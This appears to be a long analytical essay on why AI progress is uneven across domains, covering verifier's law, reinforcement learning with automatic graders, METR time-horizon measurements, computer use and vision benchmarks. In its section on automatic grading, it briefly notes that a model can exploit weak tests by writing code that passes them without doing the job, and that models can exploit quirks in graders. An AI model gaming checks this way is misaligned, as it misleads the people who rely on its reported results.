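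Mathematics has gone as predicted. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September 2026, Live Science reported. Software is well advanced but still needs people. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. Art is further behind, with the best agent matching a paid professional on only 16.1% of freelance projects in a set that includes animation and audio work. Management is hard to score because Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive, not to replace them.

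At the other end of Erdil's order, robots' 12% success rate in household tasks suggests that automating plumbing is a long way off. But repair jobs also include work that AI is good at. In Mertens and colleagues' study, language models did best on the written tasks from these jobs. Erdil's order therefore describes skills better than occupations.

So the broad order has held for two years, but this is fairly weak support for the evolutionary explanation. In 2024 chatbots were already writing code while robots struggled with laundry, and anyone extending those trends would have made much the same forecast.

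### Hard problems and open-ended reasoning

Two of Narayanan's remarks about what will stay hard for AI have become less convincing. One concerns NP-complete problems, such as fitting a timetable to a long list of conditions. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds a correct one quickly in every case. Narayanan wrote that there are strong mathematical reasons to think these problems will always be hard for AI.

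One of those reasons no longer holds. Many computer scientists assumed that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem in this family, must grow exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI's AI refuted that assumption in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new method is still not fast in the usual sense, and no one knows whether a fast one exists. The difficulty is the same for every computer and every person, so it is weak evidence of how AI compares with people.

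Narayanan also called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, and wrote that AI was still far from replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. The first claim no longer holds in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Narayanan had speculated that abstract reasoning might be impossible to learn without a foundation in perception, which evolved earlier. But models that write excellent proofs can't count tangled loops, which suggests that abstract reasoning can quite easily exist without strong perception, although these models learned from human writing, which already contains much common sense.

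The claim about law has held up better. Models succeeded on about half of the legal tasks in Mertens and colleagues' study, though none of those models was newer than August 2025. Narayanan suggests that the obstacle may be a lack of feedback rather than anything biological. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but nobody can tell an AI quickly and accurately which of a million legal arguments are good.

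## The view that progress follows data and cheap checking

A third explanation attributes uneven progress to what developers have to train on, rather than to biology. On this view, a domain advances quickly when examples are plentiful and its tasks are checkable, meaning that a person or machine can grade the answers quickly, cheaply and reliably. If AI struggles with law for lack of feedback, the age of the skill may hardly matter.

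### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei condensed this view into a short rule. He begins by observing that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but very little time to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. It is easy to propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

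According to verifier's law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
2. Checking an answer takes a few seconds.
3. Developers can check many answers at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the answer.
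5. The check can rank answers, as well as pass or fail them.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Writing an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, and writing a good set of tests does the same for many coding problems.

Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), ties progress to how far an AI can practise a task. The AI must be able to make many attempts, get a reward for each and start again from the beginning. Wei doesn't list the last condition, which matters most for physical tasks. A coding task can restart instantly after a failure, but if a robot drops a shirt, somebody has to pick it up before the next attempt.

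Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks of the past ten years, and nearly all of those benchmarks meet the first four conditions. But Wei also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would have trouble becoming popular. This leaves few uncheckable benchmarks for comparison, the same sampling problem that Narayanan found in Moravec's paradox.

The view also depends heavily on a task being "possible to solve". In timetabling, for example, developers can quickly check whether a search has succeeded, but this does not make the search any shorter.

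### Learning from an automatic grader

Games were the first domain to benefit. The rules determine who has won, so a program can play against itself and grade every game without human help. The backgammon program TD-Gammon came close to the best human players this way in the early 1990s. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, and after three days of self-play it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Self-play also keeps the games suitably difficult, because the opponent improves at the same pace as the program.

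Developers now train language models in a similar way on mathematics, code and formal logic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the goal of this training, which amounts to making the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\text{average of } \text{verify}(y, y^*) \;-\; \beta \times D(\text{model}, \text{starting model})$$

Here y is the model's answer and y* is the correct one. The verify function gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. D measures how far training has moved the model from where it started, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that movement.

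Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, for an average reward of 0.25. In a common version of the method, the two right answers score 0.75 above the average, so training makes their steps more likely. The six wrong answers score 0.25 below it, so their steps become slightly less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every answer's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model.

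For code, the grader is a set of tests the program must pass. A model can exploit weak tests by writing a program that passes them without doing the job. For proofs, the grader can be Lean, a programming language in which a computer confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. Lean is much harder to exploit, but it can only confirm the statement somebody typed in, so a person still has to check that this is the intended theorem.

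Automatic grading also helps when data run short. Bengio and colleagues estimate that there are about 10¹³ tokens, or word fragments, of high-quality public text, and leading models already train on close to that much. In mathematics and programming, a model can use computing power to produce more training data by proposing many solutions and keeping those that pass an automatic check. Most other domains can't yet do this reliably. Creative writing and strategic planning, for example, have no such check, so errors can build up as each generation of models trains on the output of the last.

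The speed of checking determines how much practice a model gets. A proof checker that takes 10 seconds can grade 8,640 attempts a day, while a robot trial that takes 3 minutes can be run 480 times a day. A prediction about an event three months away can't be graded until then. Wei thinks this speed of iteration is why AI has progressed so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

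Running many checks in parallel helps some domains more than others. A developer needs only more processors to run a thousand proof checkers, but running a thousand robots also takes floor space, repairs and people to reset the scene. Asking a thousand three-month forecasting questions at once is cheap, but a developer who waits for the answers can correct the model only about four times a year.

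### Optimisation and mathematics

Optimisation should be the best case for this view, because somebody has already chosen the measure to improve. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes. People choose the problem and write the evaluator, then let the loop run.

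One typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. It meets all five of Wei's conditions, since a computer can quickly check whether an arrangement fits and how big the outer hexagon is. Wei points out that people in machine learning usually worry that a system has only learned its training problems, but that this worry doesn't apply here. Someone who wants the answer to one valuable unsolved problem doesn't need the system to solve others.

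Most mathematics has no score that rises gradually towards a proof. Three results from autumn 2026 therefore test the view in harder conditions.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even if the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running on an internal model searched for a proof either way. After 88 hours they had a proof that the equations can break down this way for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

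People steered this search a good deal. OpenAI's staff began it after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set that includes this one. They told some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. When nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. They also used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. All of these choices were about where to look, and OpenAI describes no case of a person supplying a step of the proof.

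The second result concerns matrix multiplication, which combines two square tables of numbers into a third. With n rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969. Later researchers got it down to 2.371 by 2024, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and a 111-page paper in November proving that no lower exponent is. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows takes about a trillion steps at n³ and a billion at n^2.25, although Maier expects no change to practical computing.

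AlphaEvolve's kind of search could not have produced the November result. Running and scoring algorithms can show that a fast one exists, but it can't rule out a faster one, however many attempts fail. To do that, the model had to find an argument that covers every possible algorithm.

Lean confirmed that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The version it checked leaves out division, which the paper's theorem allows, but Strassen had shown in 1973 that leaving out division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. Several mathematicians also re-proved the October half themselves, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for other specialists.

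This result may have involved much less steering than the one for Navier–Stokes. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results it published in early October came from a single prompt to a single agent, though this one may not have. The published results were also a selection. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted its papers into 372 groups, so the model presumably failed on most of the problems. Papers not checked in Lean were less dependable. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three of them, all in algebraic geometry, after a sign error came to light.

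The third result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the logic problem 3-SAT that had supported one of Narayanan's remarks. A problem with n true-or-false variables has 2ⁿ combinations of values to try. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n.

An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, compared with about 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a Lean proof. OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

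In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's method starts to differ from trying every combination only at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. An evaluator that timed the program would never have recorded an improvement, so only a proof could show that the method was better.

### How much checking explains

Mathematics has an objective standard and can be graded quickly, so these results fit verifier's law. They fit Erdil's evolutionary view equally well, because mathematics is also a recent skill. Comparing mathematics with legal work separates the two explanations better. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in summer 2025, when models were still failing about half of Mertens and colleagues' legal tasks. Evolutionary age would not explain this difference, because legal argument is hardly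 older than algebra, but easier grading in mathematics would.

However, it isn't clear that easy grading made models so good at proofs. An olympiad answer is a written argument, which a simple program can't mark. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how a three-person team at OpenAI reached gold level with general reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal proof tools. For research-level problems, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. On Navier–Stokes, the full Lean check came after the search had ended, so for most of those 88 hours the agents and the staff had to judge for themselves which ideas were promising. Lean made the result trustworthy, but it probably did much less to guide the search.

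AI also does badly at some checkable tasks. A computer could draw millions of the tangled-loop puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* and label each with the right answer, yet leading models do very badly on that exam. Wei could reply that the law is about how easily developers can train a skill, and that they may not have tried to train this one. That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from checkability alone when a domain will progress, because somebody also has to think the training is worth paying for. Wei does make one roughly dated prediction, that AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years".

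### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Letters and business advice can't be graded against an answer key. If training on checkable tasks improves models' work on these too, as it should in Epoch AI's deep world, then training in a few easily graded domains could lead to progress in the others. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that experts disagreed about whether gains in reasoning would spread beyond mathematics and programming, and that most of the evidence came from those two fields.

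Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* using a small language model with 4 billion adjustable values. They trained each copy on 5,000 prompts and separately varied the type of prompt (maths problems or open-ended chat requests) and the grader. One grader was an automatic check of the final answer. The other was a reward model, a second AI that had learned from a large set of human preferences to score whole answers, without a correct answer to compare them with.

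| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The maths and code columns give the percentage of problems solved, and the chat columns give how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a rival's. Training on checked maths improved chat a lot, but the gain levelled off far below what training on chat achieved. More checkable material didn't help. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

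Transfer in the opposite direction is harder to reconcile with verifier's law. Training on chat, which had no answer key, raised maths and code scores almost as much as training on checked maths did. Training on checked maths kept a small lead on the hardest competition problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

One likely reason is that the untrained model already had much of the ability, and almost any sensible reward brought it out. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain in maths and code, while chat scores kept rising with more prompts. The results may therefore be weak evidence about leading models, which have already had far more training. The judge of the chat answers was also an AI, so some of the gain in chat could come from preferences it shares with the reward model.

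Other experiments from 2026 found some transfer, but it was uneven. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training a coding model on 1,700 expert-built tasks raised its scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the model already had the knowledge and had mostly learned how to finish a piece of work. All six benchmarks tested coding agents, so the result doesn't show transfer to work that can't be checked.

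*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared maths, code, database queries and general reasoning. Training in one domain improved performance in another in nine of the twelve possible pairings. Training in maths improved the other domains most, while maths improved least from training in the others.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, on identical maths data. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) looked for the cause using artificial puzzles, which made it possible to distinguish the strategies a model had learned. Encouraging particular strategies substantially improved results on unfamiliar puzzles, so two models with the same maths score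 may perform very differently on other tasks because they learned different strategies.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviewed this kind of evidence and concluded that reasoning learned from automatic graders helps much less with general question answering than with checkable problems. Developers who want better answers to open-ended questions therefore have good reason to look for ways to grade those answers directly.

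Reward models are one way to grade answers, and Yin and colleagues' results suggest that they work well for chat. Another way is to compare each answer with something prepared in advance. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) does this for open-ended writing by basing rewards on reference answers. A rubric works similarly. To grade a complaint to a landlord, for example, a developer could list the points it should contain and have a model check for each one.

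These methods make a task easier to check, just as Wei's answer keys do, so whether a domain is checkable depends partly on how much developers spend on it. However, the resulting graders are less reliable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that when a reward is less independent of the model in training, the gains depend more on quirks of the grader that the model can exploit. Some tasks also take a long time to show results, and a better grader can't shorten that wait. A grader using a rubric can score a diet plan for clarity and completeness within seconds, but it would still take years to learn whether people who follow the plan are healthier.

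## Do domains differ in speed or only in starting point?

If progress depends on fast, inexpensive checking, domains where checking is slow or expensive should fall further behind every year. If one general capability lifts every domain, weak domains should improve about as fast as strong ones, from a lower starting point. To tell which is happening, we need a scale that works in several domains, and the best candidate so far is how long a task takes a person.

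### How METR compared nine benchmarks

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced this scale for software. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. They found that time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months during 2024. (The models themselves usually work much faster than people.)

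In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure to other kinds of task. METR chose nine benchmarks that had published scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people, though the quality of those estimates varied a lot.

| Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|
| METR's own software and research tasks | Timed professionals, with estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
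| PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Average of two experts' times |
| Competition maths (MATH) | One METR researcher's own attempts, 24 of 28 correct |
| Competition maths (Mock AIME) | How long entrants should spend on each of 15 questions in a three-hour exam |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | The same researcher's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | Length of recorded demonstrations |
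| Tesla's self-driving | Distance between driver takeovers, converted at 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

The time people take when they succeed understates the difficulty of a task that most people fail, so METR adjusted the times for OSWorld and the two maths benchmarks by the share of people who succeed. People complete 72.36% of OSWorld's tasks, so a 100-second demonstration counts as 138 seconds, the average time it would take if new people kept trying until one succeeded.

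METR then related an AI's chance of success, p, to the length of the task:

$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

Here t is the human time, h is the AI's horizon, and c is the chance of guessing the answer, such as 1 in 4 on a question with four options. The slope β sets how much harder longer tasks are. Apart from the guessing term, this is the curve that Ho and colleagues used for Epoch AI's index, with human time used in place of difficulty.

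β averages roughly 0.6 on METR's own tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An AI with a one-hour horizon therefore succeeds at about 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

Where METR had scores for single tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, it fitted both h and β. But many leaderboards publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. For those, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and tried different values of h until the predicted average matched the real score. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes. The formula predicts an average of 27% for an AI with a one-minute horizon, 38% for two minutes and 50% for four. An AI that scores 38% therefore gets a horizon of two minutes.

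On METR's own tasks, this shortcut's estimates were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. It did worse on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6. There it greatly overestimated the horizon of one model with a high overall score.

### Results as of 2025

Science questions, competition maths and software formed a cluster. The leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on these benchmarks, and the horizons were doubling every 2 to 6 months. Software was in the middle, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about 4 months.

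Horizons for visual computer use, where an agent works from pictures of the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

These results describe two different ways of being behind. When two domains double at the same rate, one trails the other by a fixed time:

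$$\text{lag} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2(\text{ratio of horizons})$$

A 50-fold ratio is 5.64 doublings, so with a 4-month doubling time the lag is about 23 months. The full range of ratios, 40 to 100, gives lags of 21 to 27 months. In March 2025, a software horizon of 100 minutes implied a computer-use horizon of about two minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision of the software estimates, gives the original GPT-4 of March 2023 a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Computer use in 2025 was therefore roughly where software had been two years earlier, which is consistent with the calculated lag.

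A domain whose horizon doubles more slowly falls further behind over time. In two years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold, while one that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold. If the two started level, the faster-growing horizon would then be 28 times as long as the other. The slower one would need ten years to grow 64-fold.

Tesla's rate of progress is the only clear case of a difference in speed in METR's data, and it describes one company's product. METR based it on drivers' reports from a tracking website, and notes that Waymo, a rival, is probably far ahead.

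The shared rate of improvement in the other domains is consistent with a single general capability, but a theory based on checking would also predict fast improvement, because almost all benchmarks, including OSWorld, are easy to run and score. Computer use's low starting point is more informative. In OSWorld's analysis of 550 failures, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had planned the right steps. Erdil's evolutionary view predicts this kind of weakness in perception, but it doesn't explain why computer use improves as quickly as maths. Inaccurate clicking can't be the whole problem, because agents also had short horizons on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at it.

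### Where length does not measure difficulty

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This mostly isn't true of video understanding. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that gradual decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is almost useless as a measure of what the model can do.

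One possible reason was that long videos contain much irrelevant footage. METR tested this by running GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the relevant parts of each video. Doubling the length of those parts lowered success by only 0.9 percentage points, and the data are consistent with no effect. METR suspects that a question about an hour of video takes about as many reasoning steps as one about a minute of video. Video length is also a poor estimate of how long a person needs to answer, since they can skip through the video.

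METR therefore excluded any benchmark on which more than half the models had a β below 0.25, meaning that doubling task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The same rule would also exclude the written work tasks in Mertens and colleagues' study, where length barely affected success.

A job's price is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, and METR doesn't know why.

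Even in software, longer tasks aren't always harder. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, fitting a flexible curve to the relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

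Computer use was at the lower edge of that range in 2025. If computer tasks have a similar flat stretch, agents could go from two-minute tasks to half-hour tasks quite suddenly, which would look like catching up with other domains. Nobody can check this from overall scores, but METR put task-by-task results for OSWorld at the top of its list of future experiments.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates followed almost the same curve as METR's. The trend in ability therefore seems sound, though its conversion into human time seems less reliable.

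### Software horizons in 2026

Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of software tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Much of this change came from the tasks, since the new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. A different choice of tasks can therefore produce a difference as large as the one between 165 and 131 days.

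| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last estimate comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. By then, few of the test tasks were still too hard for the models. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, saying that anything above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks.

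*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of much longer tasks that METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The fast trend of 2024 has therefore continued for two more years on checkable software work.

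The new set also includes work that is hard to check. In one task, models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a doubling time, so nobody can yet say whether judgement is improving at the same rate as work that is easier to check, or more slowly.

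### Has computer use caught up?

If the levels for computer use and software grew at the same rate, computer use would stay about two years behind. It would reach software's 2025 level of 100 minutes in early 2027, when software's level would be 50 times higher.

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* put the best systems in 2025 at a little over 40% on OSWorld, where tasks took people a median of 112 seconds. Stanford HAI's 2026 figure was 66.3%. For a rough conversion, suppose every task takes a person 112 seconds and β is 0.6. A score of 40% then corresponds to a horizon of about 70 seconds, and 66.3% to about four minutes. That is a 3.5-fold gain, or 1.8 doublings, in about a year. Computer use was still improving quickly, though perhaps at the slow end of METR's range.

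The gap did not close. Four minutes is about 1/80 of Opus 4.5's software horizon and 1/180 of Opus 4.6's. These ratios are too crude to show that the gap has widened from 50-fold, especially because OSWorld's tasks are so short that an agent able to handle fifteen minutes of computer work would score near the top, as would one able to handle an hour.

Longer computer tasks are a better test. If the horizon had doubled every four months since March 2025, it would now be about 75 minutes, and agents should succeed at roughly 70% of half-hour tasks and more of the shorter ones. But *OSWorld 2.0* classes nearly half the tasks under half an hour as hard for agents, and few as easy. Those labels don't convert exactly into success rates, and newer models may do better, but the labels suggest a horizon well short of 75 minutes. On this evidence, computer use is still at least two years behind software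 and may be falling further behind.

### How far to trust the trends

Twofold errors in the human times are too small to explain a lag of about 23 months. If METR had overestimated every computer task's length by a factor of two, the computer-use horizon would be twice as long as it should be. At a 4-month doubling time, this would shift the estimated lag by only four months, and the doubling time wouldn't change.

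Errors that grow with task length are more serious, because they change the slope. If the estimated human times are about right for short tasks but double the true times for long ones, the latest models will seem to be improving faster than they are. This is a risk for software, where METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and most of the human times in the November set are estimates. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, acknowledges that such errors could have led it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

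The shortage of long tasks also makes single results less reliable. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025, so solving one or two more would raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which developers were deliberately training models to do. The wide error bars on each model matter less for the overall trend, because software horizons have grown from a few minutes to many hours since 2023, and an error of a factor of two either way hardly changes that.

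The selection of domains is a bigger problem. People build benchmarks for things that AI can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, so the benchmarks leave out domains where nobody expects progress. METR observes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. METR found exponential growth in every domain it examined, but that is weak evidence about the domains it didn't cover, including most physical work.

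Benchmarks are also tidier than real work. METR said in 2025 that it didn't know whether the gap was a constant factor, which would amount to a fixed lag, or a difference in rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) has since estimated the length of real task that AI completes 80% of the time, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use it. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

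Naam applies the 80% standard to both sides, so it makes all the numbers smaller but doesn't cause this gap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the 80% horizon is roughly a quarter of the 50% one. Epoch AI's own trial, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), is consistent with Naam's figures. Six leading models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

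If the factor stayed at 33, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam argues that the factor is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Tesla's figures, the only ones in METR's comparison that came from everyday use, were also the slowest to improve. This suggests that progress is slower in real use, but Naam's evidence covers only four months at one company. Staff may also give AI harder tasks as it gets better, which would keep the measured horizon short even while the models improved.

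## Seeing and generating images and video

Programs that recognise pictures and programs that make them learn from much the same photographs and film on the internet, but developers grade them differently. Developers can check a program's count of the people in a photograph against the right answer. A request for a picture of a harbour at dawn has no single right answer, so developers usually show people two attempts and ask which they prefer. Perception and generation should advance together if the supply of data decides the pace of progress, but perception should be ahead if ease of checking matters more.

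### The 2012 jump

ImageNet gave machine vision researchers their first very large set of labelled photographs, which were collected from the web and labelled by online workers. From 2010 a yearly contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, and gave each program five guesses per photograph. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

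The network had about 60 million adjustable values, so it would mostly have memorised a much smaller collection of pictures. Training it also required an enormous number of small multiplications. A video-game graphics card does thousands of these at once, and two cards finished the training in under a week. By 2015 the best programs made fewer mistakes in the contest than a person who had practised for it.

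Labels like these teach a program to name what is in a picture, but not to follow one line through a tangle. Much newer models have done badly on that kind of task.

### From pixels to tokens

Today's chatbots can answer questions about an image only after converting it into a form that a language model can process. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced how this works in Qwen3.8, a Chinese model. The model's encoder, which handles images, cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Further layers compare the patches with one another. A last step merges each block of four patches into one token, the same kind of unit the model uses for a fragment of a word. A picture of 800 by 800 pixels becomes 25 rows of 25 tokens.

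Each token holds 2,048 numbers in place of the 3,072 colour values in its square. This compression is mild, but the encoder keeps coarse patterns much better than fine ones. Zhan and colleagues tried to rebuild the original squares from the finished tokens with a linear formula. For stripes that repeated more often than about every 42 pixels, the formula recovered less than half of the variation.

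The language model can't use some of the detail that survives in the tokens. In another test, the researchers placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A simple classifier could read the number of shapes from the tokens every time. The language model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens, 27% of the time when there were ten of each, and never when there were more shapes than tokens. Its attention moved about one token for each number it counted, so it probably had no way to count two shapes in the same token.

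Enlarging the picture gets round both problems, even though it adds no information. One test photograph shows a shoe with four white stripes, which cover only two tokens, and the model counted three. When the researchers enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the stripes covered eight tokens and the model counted four. (Three is also the number of stripes on a very famous brand of shoe, so the model may have been falling back on what it remembered when the picture was unclear.)

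### Puzzles that children can do

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 picture questions that need almost no language or knowledge. The questions were developed from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. Some involve finding the piece that fits a gap or counting the blocks in a pile. In one, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to match each item to its bin. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%.

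The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to children from one school, with 20 children in each age group. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. With so few questions and only one school, the comparisons with specific ages don't mean much, but the gap between the models and the adults is far too large to be due to sampling.

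By July 2026 the best score was close to that of adults. The later figures come from *Kimi K2.6* and *Kimi K3*, model cards in which the Chinese company Moonshot AI compares its models with rivals.

| Model | Scores published | Picture only | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
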